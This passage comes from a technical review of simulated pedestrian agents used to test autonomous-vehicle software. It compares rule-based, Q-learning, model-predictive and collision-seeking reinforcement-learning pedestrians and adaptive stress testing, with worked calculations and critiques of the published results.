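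Engineers can also change where the pedestrian starts. Chance describes a program that learned which starting positions had worked well and used them more often. This raised the hit rate by 5.0% for random agents, 10.8% for proximity agents and 13.3% for election agents. Random agents probably gained less because a good starting position is of little use to a pedestrian who then moves at random. The program increased computing time by about 52% for proximity agents and 41% for election agents.

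### Results with a single pedestrian

In the 2019 study, a single rule-following pedestrian produced more than twice as many interesting tests as a random one. Rule-following pedestrians also did better than random ones in the 2025 study. The table shows the 2025 results for one pedestrian and the length of each agent's program in the 2019 study.

| Agent | Hit rate | Runs per interesting test | Behaviour score | Computing time | Lines of code (2019) |
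|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 26 | −4.2 | 0.72 ms | 23 |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 18 | −6.0 | 0.71 ms | 82 |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 9 | −3.0 | 2.82 ms | 86 |
| Election | 11.2% | 9 | −3.0 | 2.82 ms | 235 |

With 500 runs per agent, these rates correspond to 19, 28, 56 and 56 interesting tests. The difference between the two random agents could easily be due to chance. The difference between the constrained random and proximity agents is too large to attribute to chance. It is also more informative, because both agents walk along the pavement and then cross, so the gain comes from using the car to decide when to cross.

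The proximity and election agents have the same hit rate and the same behaviour score to four decimal places, as they should when there is only one pedestrian to elect. In the 2019 study, however, the election agent was ahead by 2.2% with a single pedestrian, which Chance and colleagues do not explain. With 1,000 runs of each agent, a gap of that size could arise if the pedestrians chose their direction along the pavement at random and the two programs drew different random numbers. The gap is therefore not evidence that the election helps when there is only one pedestrian.

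Even the proximity agent fails in almost nine runs out of ten in the 2025 study. Franco-Vivo tuned the agents' settings in preliminary tests but does not report the trigger distance, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure rate comes from the rule and how much from the distance chosen. A distance that suits pedestrians on one pavement but not those on the other would by itself waste many runs.

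The proximity agent also needs only four more lines of code than the constrained random agent. The election agent needs 149 more than the proximity agent, and with one pedestrian those extra lines make no difference. Chance and colleagues concluded that a moderate amount of programming brings most of the benefit and that further programming brings diminishing returns.

The proximity agent takes about four times as long to run as a random one because it has to keep checking where the car is. If the published times are per test, each interesting test takes about 25 milliseconds to produce with a proximity agent, 19 with a random agent and 13 with a constrained random agent. Random agents may therefore be the faster way to collect interesting tests in a simple two-dimensional world. In a detailed simulator, however, running the sensors and the driving software takes far longer than moving the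 pedestrian. If each run took one minute, 100 interesting tests would take about 44 hours with random pedestrians and 15 hours with proximity pedestrians.

### CARLA's built-in pedestrian

CARLA's built-in pedestrian follows rules written to fill streets with plausible walkers, not to produce encounters. According to Wang and colleagues, the user sets a destination and a maximum speed, and the simulator moves the pedestrian along a suitable path without predicting how vehicles will move.

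CARLA's source file for handling pedestrian routes, *WalkerManager.cpp*, can pick a random destination and obtain a route to it as a list of points. The pedestrian heads for each point in turn, moves on once it is within a metre of that point, and gets a new destination at the end of the route. Jan, Kleen and Berns, in *Self-aware Pedestrians Modeling for Testing Autonomous Vehicles in Simulation*, explain that CARLA assigns costs to locations, which keeps its pedestrians mostly on footpaths and crossings.

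In CARLA, a setting in *WalkerNavigation.h* controls the percentage of pedestrians who can enter the road. Under the rules in *WalkerController.h*, the simulator randomly decides once for each pedestrian whether they can, and those who can't stay off the road for the rest of the run, whatever the traffic.

The code also includes a crude check for traffic before a pedestrian crosses. When a route leads from the pavement into the road, the program inserts an event that, according to CARLA's documentation, makes the pedestrian pause and check for nearby vehicles. In CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp*, the pause ends once there is no vehicle within a distance of 6.0 (presumably metres) in the direction of the crossing. A pedestrian who has waited longer than 60 (presumably seconds) gives up and takes a new route.

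This check uses distance and does not estimate time to arrival, which is what people mainly need to know. A car at 30 km/h covers 6 metres in 0.7 seconds. If the car is 10 metres away, the check does not detect it, and the pedestrian may step out 1.2 seconds before it arrives. A car that has stopped close by to let the pedestrian cross could instead keep the pedestrian at the kerb. All pedestrians are also equally cautious under this rule. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the CARLA pedestrian behaved deterministically, and any variation between runs came from the car.

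Jan and colleagues wrote a more detailed set of rules for pedestrian zones, where people and driverless shuttles share a space without kerbs. At regular intervals, each pedestrian compares a limited number of directions, weighing how far it could walk before meeting an obstacle against how directly it would approach its goal. Directions that cross a vehicle's path get a worse rating. The pedestrian then sets its speed to the lower of its preferred speed and the distance to the obstacle divided by a minimum time to collision. If it prefers 1.5 metres a second and the minimum is two seconds, an obstacle 2 metres ahead slows it to 1 metre a second. If a vehicle is about to cross its path, the pedestrian stops and waits.

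Each of the two rules about vehicles can be switched off, so that a pedestrian ignores vehicles when choosing a direction or does not wait for them. Jan and colleagues call such behaviour "childlike". Switching off one rule is an easy way to produce a careless pedestrian who otherwise walks normally. It does not control timing, though, so a dangerous encounter still depends on the pedestrian and the vehicle reaching the same place at the same time.

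### Social forces

Many simulators move pedestrians with a social-force model, which the physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár introduced in 1995. It represents a person's motives as forces. One force pulls the pedestrian toward the destination, while others push the pedestrian away from cars, walls and other people. At each time step, the simulator adds up these forces to update the pedestrian's speed and direction.

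Muktadir (2024), in *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads*, gives the usual formula for the pull of the destination:

F = (v₀e − v) / τ

Here v₀ is the speed at which the pedestrian wants to walk, e is the direction of the destination, v is the current velocity and τ is the relaxation time, which sets how quickly the pedestrian adjusts. Suppose someone standing still wants to walk at 1.4 metres per second and has a relaxation time of half a second. The initial acceleration is 2.8 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it has fallen to 0.8 metres per second squared, so the pedestrian speeds up smoothly and levels off at the desired speed.

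The method produces smooth motion and needs few parameters, but it works less well near cars. In one published version, which Muktadir criticises, an oval force field around the vehicle pushes the pedestrian straight outwards. This can send someone diagonally down the road, although people in danger usually hurry across or go back the way they came. The same situation also always produces the same escape, so driving software can easily predict what the pedestrian will do.

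### The six-state jaywalker

Muktadir and the computer scientist Jim Whitehead tried to fix both problems in a model they published in 2022, the adversarial jaywalker. It combines social forces with a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when a condition is met. Each state has its own forces and rules:

| State | What the pedestrian does | What ends it |
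|---|---|---|
| Initialising | Gets a starting area, a destination and personal traits | The set-up is complete |
| Waiting | Stands at the roadside | The pedestrian accepts a gap |
| Crossing | Walks towards the destination | Arrival, a shock or imminent danger |
| Frozen | Stops in the lane, for instance after dropping something | A time limit |
| Survival | Escapes from an approaching car | The risk of collision has passed |
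| Finished | Has reached the other side | – |

The change from waiting to crossing depends on gap acceptance. Muktadir takes a published formula by Brewer and colleagues, with coefficients of 6.2064 and −0.9420. If it is a standard logistic curve, the chance of crossing ahead of a car that seems to be g seconds away is

1 / (1 + exp(6.2064 − 0.9420g)).

That gives a crossing probability of about 8% for a gap of four seconds, 50% for 6.6 seconds and 79% for eight. The probability rises with the gap, as it does for real people. This is a large improvement on a random agent, which is equally likely to cross at any gap, and it requires only two coefficients.

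The model then adjusts the result in two ways. It multiplies the true gap by a weight, normally 0.9, because pedestrians can misjudge the gap. It also has four risk levels: a normal jaywalker follows the formula, a cautious one is 20% less likely to cross, a risky one is twice as likely, and an extreme one never waits.

The weight of 0.9 seems to have the opposite of its intended effect. Muktadir writes that it makes the perceived gap longer than the real one, to create risky situations, but multiplying by 0.9 makes the gap shorter. A car six seconds away seems 5.4 seconds away, and the chance of crossing falls from about 37% to 25%. A weight above 1 would produce the intended overconfidence. Anyone reusing the model should check this number first, because it makes the default jaywalker more careful than one that follows the original formula.

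The survival state replaces the push from the car's force field. It takes over when the perceived gap shrinks to about the time needed to cross the lane. The pedestrian is then meant to retreat to an earlier position or speed up. Muktadir and Whitehead had implemented only the retreat when they ran their tests in CARLA.

The 30 runs each had one pedestrian and one car on a road with two 3-metre lanes, and the car could brake in an emergency. The shortest route across was 12 metres, but some pedestrians walked as far as 20 because they turned back partway. They turned back at different points and by different distances, and in some runs not at all. The model therefore produces hesitant, varied crossings that a proximity agent cannot. The results include no comparison with recorded pedestrians and no count of near misses, so it is unclear how realistic the retreats are or how often the model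 produces a useful test.

The name "adversarial" fits the planned model better than the one tested. Muktadir and Whitehead intended reinforcement learning to choose the riskier options and the strength of the forces, but the version that ran in CARLA used hand-chosen settings. Wang and colleagues therefore class the jaywalker as a rule-based controller.

### Timing a dummy to the car

Official crash-avoidance tests use a script, the most rigid kind of rule. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, moves a dummy across a test track in front of a real car. Chance and colleagues compare their test to one of these, CPNA-25, in which an adult dummy walks out from the near side of the road. The 25 means that a car that fails to brake will hit the dummy 25% of the way across the car's front.

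The test equipment starts the dummy according to the car's time to arrival. If the dummy takes three seconds to reach the impact point, it has to set off when the car is three seconds away, which is 25 metres at 30 km/h. The car will then hit the dummy unless it brakes or steers away, so engineers can attribute an avoided collision to the car's response and compare different cars on equal terms.

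Such a test would not be interesting by the Bristol definition. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a dummy walking at 5 km/h, the dummy steps into the car's path about a third of a second before the impact, far too late to brake from 30 km/h. The car can pass the test because the dummy is visible as it walks towards the road, and good software starts to brake before the dummy gets there. The precondition zone leaves out this approach and classes every pedestrian who steps out inside the stopping distance as unavoidable, even one the car could have seen coming for three seconds.

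Once the car responds, a script no longer determines how the encounter unfolds. If the car slows down early, the dummy walks on at the same pace and the close encounter never happens. That is fine for rating cars, since avoiding the encounter is the purpose of the test. It is less useful for an engineer who wants to know how the software handles a difficult moment later in the same encounter.

Muktadir describes a real recording in which a pedestrian on a four-lane road walked towards the lane of an approaching car, turned away as if giving up, then turned back and crossed right in front of it. The driver had slowed slightly and nobody was hurt. In a replay, the final turn would no longer bring the pedestrian right in front of the car under test if it went a little faster or slower than this driver.

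RePed, a later model in the same thesis, avoids this problem by recording the pedestrian's path relative to the car. It stores each important point of the walk as a lane, counted from the car's own, and a distance ahead of the car. If the car speeds up or changes lane, the points move with it, so the pedestrian still turns back at the critical distance. Between the points, small programs add manoeuvres such as flinching, stopping or retreating. The engineer gets the wanted encounter almost regardless of how the car drives, but loses some realism. If the car brakes early to give the pedestrian room, the same near miss may still occur, although the real pedestrian might then have crossed calmly.

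### What fixed rules can and cannot do

Rules make failures easy to investigate. A proximity pedestrian steps out when the car comes within a set distance, so the engineer knows what triggered it. If the software avoids the pedestrian at a threshold of 36 metres and hits it at 35, the engineer has found the limit of what the software can handle and can repeat the same test after a repair. The engineer can't do this with a learned agent that changes its behaviour after more training. Rules are also the easiest way to include behaviour that rarely appears in recordings. An engineer can write a state in which a pedestrian drops their keys in the road and stops for two seconds, without needing recorded examples.

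The same simplicity makes rule-based pedestrians look artificial to anyone who watches more than a few of them. Proximity agents all step out at the same distance, and only when it has become dangerous. In Franco-Vivo's results, proximity and election agents had the lowest action coverage, meaning that their actions varied the least. Software could therefore pass a hundred interesting tests with such an agent and still fail against a pedestrian who sets off half a second later.

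An engineer can easily fix some of this by drawing the trigger distance and walking speed at random from a sensible range in each run. This varies the encounters while keeping the hit rate well above that of a random agent. Chance and colleagues suggest going further and giving agents personalities that can be adjusted to produce edge cases. The jaywalker's four risk levels are a simple version of that idea, though doubling a probability is only a guess at how a reckless person differs from a careful one.

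Muktadir warns that rule-based models become hard to manage once they have hundreds of branches, and that a rule written for two road users may give odd results when a third arrives. A rule also fails when the scene lacks something it needs. For example, a speed formula based on crosswalk length doesn't work for someone crossing where there is no crosswalk. The engineer also has to supply the useful timing. The trigger distances worked out above hold for one car speed, one stopping distance and one road layout, and the engineer must recalculate them if any of these changes.

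## Pedestrians that optimise or learn to create interesting tests

With a fixed rule, the engineer has to work out when the pedestrian should step out. In Franco-Vivo's study, a Q-learning agent learns the timing from repeated attempts, and a model predictive control (MPC) agent calculates it at each step from a forecast of where the car will be. Franco-Vivo concludes that these two agents best combine interesting tests with realistic behaviour, and that MPC is more realistic but needs more computation than Q-learning.

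### Learning when to cross

Q-learning keeps a number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. It estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After every step, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

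Suppose the reward follows the 2019 points system, and a pedestrian at the kerb steps into the road when the car is 35 metres away. The agent's estimate for this action is 20. The step costs six points, one for the second that passes and five for being in the road. The best estimate in the new situation, with the pedestrian in the road and the car 26 metres away, is 60. With α at 0.2 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate is

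20 + 0.2 × (−6 + 0.9 × 60 − 20) = 25.6.

If the estimate for waiting at the kerb was 24, the agent would usually have waited before this update and will now usually cross. It stepped out the first time only because Q-learning agents typically take occasional random actions to test options with lower estimates.

Learning can be slow because the large reward comes only at the end. The first time the pedestrian enters the precondition zone, the agent raises its value estimate for the last step alone, and that value takes many more runs to spread back to the earlier decision at the kerb. Successes are also rare at first. A single random pedestrian enters the zone in 3.8% of runs, so an agent that starts by exploring at random needs about 260 runs for ten successes. One remedy is a curriculum, in which the agent practises easy tasks before hard ones. *RL-Godot Pedestrian Simulation* (Vizzari,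 Falbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pedestrian simulator that uses this approach. On the Bristol road, early training runs could start with the pedestrian at the kerb and the car at a helpful distance.

The number of estimates is another obstacle. The 2019 grid has 792 cells, and the car drives along it in eleven ticks. With five actions, a full table for one pedestrian would need 792 × 11 × 5 = 43,560 entries, most of which the agent would rarely visit. CAV-Gym has no grid, so a table would first require dividing positions into ranges.

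Chance describes an earlier Bristol agent that used approximate Q-learning instead of a table. This method calculates each estimate from a few features of the scene, such as whether the car is moving towards the pedestrian, and learns how much weight to give each feature, so one experience changes the estimates for every similar situation. The agent learned in about ten runs. Three random pedestrians succeed in 42.7% of runs on that road, so if the agents trained in threes, even ten runs would have contained several successes.

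In tests with three pedestrians, the learning agent reached a hit rate of 94.4%, compared with 85.5% for the proximity agent. It needed 251 lines of code instead of 86 and about 4.6 times as much processor time. Chance reports no behaviour score for the learning agent, so the result shows only that learning can improve the timing.

The choice of features limits what such an agent can learn. If the only feature is the distance to the car, and each action's estimate is linear in that distance, the agent's preference between crossing and waiting can switch at only one distance. At best, the agent learns the proximity rule with a learned threshold. To account for its starting position, it also needs a feature such as the time it would take to reach the car's path.

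### What the study leaves out about learning

Franco-Vivo took the Q-learning agent from CAV-Gym and explains the principle, but does not report what the agent observes, what earns a reward, how long it trained, or its learning rate, discount factor and rate of random actions. These details cannot be inferred from CAV-Gym's default settings, because Franco-Vivo tuned the agents in preliminary tests. The Trustworthy Systems Lab's *CAV MAS*, the program behind the 2019 study, includes only the four simpler agents. Chance's slides mention a Q-learning vehicle in CAV-Gym that uses features. The 2025 pedestrian may do the same, but Franco-Vivo does not say so.

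Two of these omissions affect how to read the results. If the agent was still learning during the 500 tests, its hit rate averages weaker early attempts with better later ones, and a fully trained agent would do better. If its reward was the behaviour score, the agent was trained on the same measure that the study used to judge its realism. That would be a natural choice of reward, since Chance and colleagues introduced their points system to steer agents towards realistic behaviour.

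### Planning a few seconds ahead

An MPC agent needs no training. At each step it forecasts the car's movement over a limited period, the horizon, and looks for the sequence of its own moves with the lowest total cost. It carries out only the first move, then observes the scene again and makes a new plan. If the car brakes, the next plan starts from the car's new position and speed.

The Bristol car never brakes, so a forecast that assumes constant speed is exactly right. Replanning would be more useful against a car that responds.

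The search takes a lot of computation because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the horizon. A pedestrian with five possible moves per step has 625 plans for four steps and almost ten million for ten. Franco-Vivo's agent moves continuously, within limits on speed, acceleration and turning, so it needs an optimisation method instead of a list of every plan. Franco-Vivo suggests genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and combine the best candidate plans, because several processor cores can share the work. That could shorten the wait for each plan even if the total computation stayed the same.

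### The cost function

The cost that the agent minimises has three terms:

w₁ ∫ ‖P(t) − C(t)‖ dt + w₂ ∫ I(P(t) ∈ R) dt + w₃ Σ I(‖θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ‖ > ε)

Both integrals run from now to the end of the horizon. In the first term, P is the pedestrian's position and C the car's, so the cost increases with the distance between them at every moment. In the second, R is the road and I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the number of seconds the pedestrian spends in the road. The third term counts changes of direction, where θᵢ is the walking direction at step i and ε is the smallest turn that counts (unrelated to the ε of the random agents). The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set each term's importance. Only their ratios matter, since doubling all three leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

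The first term draws the pedestrian towards the car and the other two are meant to keep the behaviour plausible, so changing the weights should trade interesting tests against realism. For example, a pedestrian stands at the kerb, 3 metres from the middle of the lane, and the car is 36 metres away, travelling at 9 metres a second. The agent plans four one-second steps and covers 1.5 metres in each step it walks. It can stay on the pavement, or wait before walking to the middle of the lane and stopping there. In the table, w₁ is 1, changes of direction are ignored, and the distance to the car is measured at the end of each second and summed.

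| Plan | Car's distance when the pedestrian reaches its path | Sum of distances | Seconds in the road | Cheapest plan when w₂ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set off at once | 27 m | 54.04 | 4 | below 0.19 |
| Wait one second | 18 m | 54.23 | 3 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Wait two seconds | 9 m | 54.54 | 2 | 0.31 to 1.68 |
| Wait three seconds | 0 m | 56.40 | 1 | never |
| Stay on the pavement | – | 57.90 | 0 | above 1.68 |

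With a low w₂, the pedestrian sets off at once and is still standing in the lane when the precondition zone arrives. A slightly higher w₂ produces an interesting test in which the pedestrian spends one second less in the road. Between 0.31 and 1.68, the pedestrian spends even less time in the road, but the test is useless because they step out when the car is 9 metres away, inside its 12-metre stopping distance. Above 1.68, the pedestrian stays on the pavement.

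The late crossings occur because the cost function contains no term for entering the precondition zone. Its first term uses closeness to the car as a substitute, and the pedestrian is closest when the car can no longer stop. When the car is 21 metres away, moving from the kerb to the middle of the lane shortens the distance to it by only 21 centimetres. When the car is level with the pedestrian, the same move shortens the distance by 3 metres. The first term therefore mostly rewards being in the lane at the moment of impact. An extra term that lowered the cost when the pedestrian entered the zone would direct the agent towards the tests engineers want.

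The planning horizon also matters. With w₂ at 0.25, planning four seconds ahead produces an interesting test. If the agent planned only one second ahead, the benefit of stepping out would be too small until the car was 18 metres away, and the pedestrian would reach the car's path when the car was 9 metres away.

Franco-Vivo describes the third term as a penalty for changing direction in the road, but the formula counts changes anywhere, including the turn from the pavement into the road. With w₂ at 0.25, the best crossing in the table scores 2.9 better than staying on the pavement. If the pedestrian had to turn to cross, any w₃ above 2.9 would keep it on the pavement. The term discourages zigzags, but also the hesitations and retreats that real pedestrians show.

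Franco-Vivo reports neither the weights nor the horizon, so readers cannot tell where the published agent lies on the trade-off, or how many of its failures involved pedestrians who stepped out too late. In principle, though, MPC makes the trade-off easy to explore, because an engineer can change a weight and rerun the tests, whereas a Q-learning agent would need retraining after its rewards changed.

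### Hit rates for a single pedestrian

Both agents produced more interesting tests than the simpler agents when the pedestrian was alone. Franco-Vivo's score column has a factor of 10⁴, so a score of −0.63 presumably means about −6,300 points.

| Agent | Hit rate | Behaviour score (× 10⁴) | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | −4.23 | 0.7 ms |
| Proximity | 11.2% | −2.99 | 2.8 ms |
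| Q-learning | 16.0% | −0.63 | 5.0 ms |
| MPC | 14.1% | −0.57 | 10.3 ms |

The results do not show that Q-learning finds more interesting tests than MPC. With 500 tests per agent, the 1.9-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. Two equally good agents would differ by 1.9 points or more about four times in ten. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.9 points would take around 5,500 tests of each agent. The MPC rate cannot come from exactly 500 tests. It would fit 141 successes in 1,000, but the gap would still be within the margin of error.

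The evidence that Q-learning produces more interesting tests than the proximity agent is stronger. It produced 80 to the proximity agent's 56, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. Chance alone would produce MPC's smaller lead over the proximity agent about one time in six. Comparing the agents test by test could be more precise, because they all start from the same positions, but Franco-Vivo publishes only the overall rates.

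Both hit rates are low for agents that are meant to time their crossings well. Franco-Vivo places pedestrians only where an avoidable collision is possible, and the car's speed never changes. An agent that timed every crossing correctly should therefore succeed in nearly every test, yet Q-learning fails in 84% of them and MPC in about 86%. The time-based trigger described earlier, which adds the walking time to the car's braking allowance, could in principle do much better without learning or optimisation. The two advanced agents may therefore outperform this proximity agent partly because its trigger distance was poorly chosen.

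### The cost of each agent

Of the two parts of Franco-Vivo's conclusion, the claim that Q-learning needs less computation than MPC is better supported. A trained Q-learning agent only compares its estimates for the available actions, while MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step. The measured times differ by a factor of two.

The comparison seems to leave out training time. At 5 milliseconds of agent time per run, 1,000 training runs would take five seconds in a simple two-dimensional world. In a detailed simulator that took a minute per run, they would take almost 17 hours, far more than MPC's extra 5 milliseconds per test would add up to in an ordinary test campaign. To avoid this, Chance proposes training the agents in the simple world and then transferring them to CARLA. A transferred agent keeps its timing only if the car and pedestrian move in much the same way in both simulators.

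### Whether predictive control is more realistic

Franco-Vivo claims that MPC behaves more like a person than Q-learning does, based on behaviour scores for groups of one to five pedestrians. MPC's score is about 9% closer to zero than Q-learning's with one pedestrian, and about 19% closer with five. Franco-Vivo does not report how much the scores vary between runs, so it is hard to tell whether either gap is more than chance.

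Another reason for MPC's high score is probably that its cost function and the behaviour score both seem to penalise time in the road. This would raise MPC's score whether or not real pedestrians try to limit their time in the road, and Franco-Vivo compared none of the agents with human data.

The cost function gives reason to doubt the resemblance. People cross a road to get to the other side, but Franco-Vivo's formula contains no destination, and the only incentive to leave the pavement is to get closer to the car. In the example above, a pedestrian who sets off at once and keeps walking has a summed distance of 57.2, compared with 54.0 for one who stops in the middle of the lane. Both spend four seconds in the road, so the formula favours stopping in front of the approaching car. A model of an ordinary pedestrian would need to reward reaching the far pavement and penalise being close to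 the car, whereas the formula's first term rewards being close.

The large gap in score between the two advanced agents and the proximity agent is less likely to be due to chance, but it has a simpler explanation than human-like judgement. A proximity pedestrian starts to cross whenever the car is within range, even if it will reach the car's path too late, and then keeps collecting penalties while it is in the road. An agent that predicts or has learned that crossing will gain nothing can stay on the pavement. The score would count staying there as natural behaviour, although an ordinary person might well cross once the car had gone.

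According to Franco-Vivo, the behaviour score reflects success in reaching edge cases as well as realism, so it overlaps with the hit rate. This overlap probably doesn't explain why Q-learning scored about 23,600 points higher than the proximity agent. Q-learning had 24 more successes, so if the points are totals over 500 tests, each extra success would have to be worth nearly 1,000 points to explain the difference, ten times the reward in the 2019 system.

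The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that an agent can beat a simple rule on hit rate and behaviour score at the same time, which is narrower than Franco-Vivo's conclusion. Q-learning beat the proximity agent on both measures, and MPC beat it on score with a hit rate that was at least comparable. Better timing can improve both measures, because a pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment spends time in the road without producing an interesting test. In the worked example, raising w₂ from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts the time in the road by a second and still produces an interesting test. The trade-off begins only when w₂ is raised so far that the pedestrian steps out too late.

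## Pedestrians trained to cause collisions

The Bristol car never brakes, but other researchers train the pedestrian against a car that does, and reward the pedestrian when the car hits it. Because the pedestrian learns from the tested car's reactions, it can find weaknesses in that car, but it may need retraining when developers change the car's software.

Rewarding collisions also changes the timing that the pedestrian learns. The Bristol points system favours stepping out just beyond the car's stopping distance. A pedestrian rewarded for collisions should instead step out just inside that distance, where even a car with good brakes cannot stop in time. Unless the designers prevent it, training for collisions will produce the unavoidable encounters that Chance and colleagues tried to exclude.

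### The suicidal pedestrian

The best-known agent of this kind is the pedestrian in *Suicidal Pedestrian* (Yang, 2023), a reinforcement-learning agent in CARLA. It has two alternative rewards, one for any collision with the car and one for a collision at high speed. Yang's master's thesis, also called *Suicidal Pedestrian*, describes the learning method as continuous and model-free, meaning that the pedestrian chooses from a continuous range of movements without predicting the car's motion.

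Scripted tests usually fix where the pedestrian starts and which way it walks. Yang limits only the starting distance between pedestrian and car, so the two can start anywhere on the map. The pedestrian then moves freely, and engineers don't have to write a separate scenario for each street.

Yang tried the agent on two driving programs that had learned by imitation to drive directly from sensor data. Such programs are a natural target because examples of ordinary driving include few people walking straight at the car. Yang reports that the pedestrian exposed decision errors in both test vehicles, and proposes several collision-based measures for scoring the pedestrian and the car. A collision by itself doesn't prove a decision error, so an engineer has to check whether the car had time to stop.

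Priisalu, Paduraru and Sminchisescu (2023), in *Varied Realistic Autonomous Vehicle Collision Scenario Generation*, object that real streets are unlikely to contain several pedestrians who all behave abnormally. Their program learns where to place cars and pedestrians so that collisions occur while each pedestrian tries to reach a destination. The collisions then result from the starting positions, which are easier to defend as realistic than a pedestrian who seeks out the car.

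Wang, Ebel and colleagues penalise collisions instead of rewarding them. Their pedestrian, which also learns in CARLA, gains 40 points for reaching the opposite pavement, loses 120 if a car hits it, and loses 3 for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle.

### Rewarding the force of the impact

*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2023) rewards the pedestrian according to the severity of the collision. The pedestrian moves at 2 metres a second and controls only its direction, which it can change every 0.05 seconds. The car approaches at 7 metres a second and can't steer. It brakes when the pedestrian is in the road and less than 10 metres away.

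At each step, the pedestrian gains 10/(1 + d) points for moving towards the car, where d is the distance in metres, and loses 10/(1 + d) + 1 points for moving away. At 4 metres, it gains 2 points or loses 3. (The paper's summary table reverses these labels, but the equations fit what the pedestrian learned.) For a collision, it gains ten times the change in its momentum (mass times velocity).

Chen and colleagues treat the collision as perfectly elastic, as if the pedestrian bounced off the car. When the car is much heavier, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about twice their closing speed. For a 75-kilogram pedestrian and a closing speed of 5 metres a second, the change in momentum is 750 kg·m/s. The change would be about half that if the pedestrian ended up moving along with the car, so the published figures probably overstate the force of a real impact.

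The new agent produced an average change in momentum of 474 kg·m/s, compared with 286 for a pedestrian that earned a fixed reward for any collision and 376 for one that moved by social forces. The new agent's lead is unsurprising, since the team trained it to maximise this change. The fixed-reward agent's results varied by only 0.14 around their average, which suggests that it had learned one kind of collision and repeated it from every starting point.

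Both learning agents stayed on the pavement until the car was close, because the car ignored them there. A developer could use this finding to make the car slow down for people near the kerb. The car's weak assumed braking also contributes to the collisions. At the stated deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 9.8 metres to stop from 7 metres a second, compared with 3.5 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

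In the last few steps, the momentum-seeking pedestrian turns to meet the car head-on. This makes the impact more severe, but the developer learns little from it, because by then the car is already braking and has no other way to respond. A person in that position would be more likely to jump aside.

### Searching for the most likely collision

Adaptive stress testing also looks for collisions, but gives priority to those that require the least unusual behaviour. Researchers first applied it to software that keeps aircraft apart, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues adapted it to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*.

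Each run starts from the same positions. At every time step, the search program chooses six numbers for each pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors in the car's sensor readings of position and velocity. The simulator moves the pedestrian, adds the errors to the readings and smooths them with a filter. The driving software then decides whether to brake. The simulator returns whether a collision has occurred and how probable the chosen numbers were, and the search uses this to improve its next choices.

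The search works without access to the driving software's internals. It controls everything that would otherwise be random, so an engineer can replay any collision exactly by repeating the same sequence of choices.

The reward R depends on how the step ends:

- R = 0 if there is a collision.
- R = −10,000 − 1,000 × d if time runs out without one, where d is the final distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
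- R = −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M is the Mahalanobis distance between the chosen action and the expected one.

The penalty is large enough that any run ending in a collision scores better than one without, however strangely the pedestrian behaves. The distance term favours runs that came close to a collision, which helps early in the search, when no run has yet ended in one.

To find the Mahalanobis distance M for independent quantities, we count how many standard deviations each one is from its expected value, square these numbers, add them and take the square root. Suppose the model expects no acceleration, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second squared across the road and 0.1 along it. A pedestrian who accelerates by 0.6 across and 0.4 along is then three standard deviations from the expected value across the road and four along it, so M = √(3² + 4²) = 5. With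 natural logarithms, the penalty is log(1 + 5), or about 1.8.

The logarithm has an awkward effect. Under a Gaussian (bell-curve) model like the one in this study, the probability of an action falls with M²/2, so one violent movement is far less likely than a series of mild ones. The penalty of log(1 + M) ranks them the other way round:

| Movement over ten steps | Sum of log(1 + M) | Sum of M | Sum of M²/2 |
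|---|---|---|---|
| One step with M = 10, the rest with M = 0 | 2.4 | 10 | 50 |
| Ten steps with M = 1 | 6.9 | 10 | 5 |

The search would choose the single violent movement, although the study's own pedestrian model makes the gentle one far more probable. The collision with the highest reward is therefore not always the most likely one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend a reward proportional to the logarithm of each action's probability. This avoids the problem because the rewards over a run then add up to a value proportional to the logarithm of the whole run's probability.

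They also explain that the most likely failure is worth finding because no other single failure can be more probable. This limit holds only if the search finds the true maximum, and they acknowledge that it can instead get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours. The limit also does not apply to the overall risk, since many individually unlikely failures can add up.

### The crosswalk experiment

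Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested a simple driving program on a two-lane road with a pedestrian crossing and no other traffic. The car's target speed is 25 miles an hour. The program treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and stops behind them, but ignores anyone who has not yet entered the road. The team left this weakness in deliberately, to see whether the search would find it.

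They compared Monte Carlo tree search with deep reinforcement learning. The tree search keeps a branching record of the sequences it has tried and explores the promising branches further. In the reinforcement learning version, a neural network learns which pedestrian movements and sensor errors to choose in each situation. Each call advances the simulator by one time step.

| Scenario | Calls, tree search | Reward, tree search | Calls, neural network | Reward, neural network |
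|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

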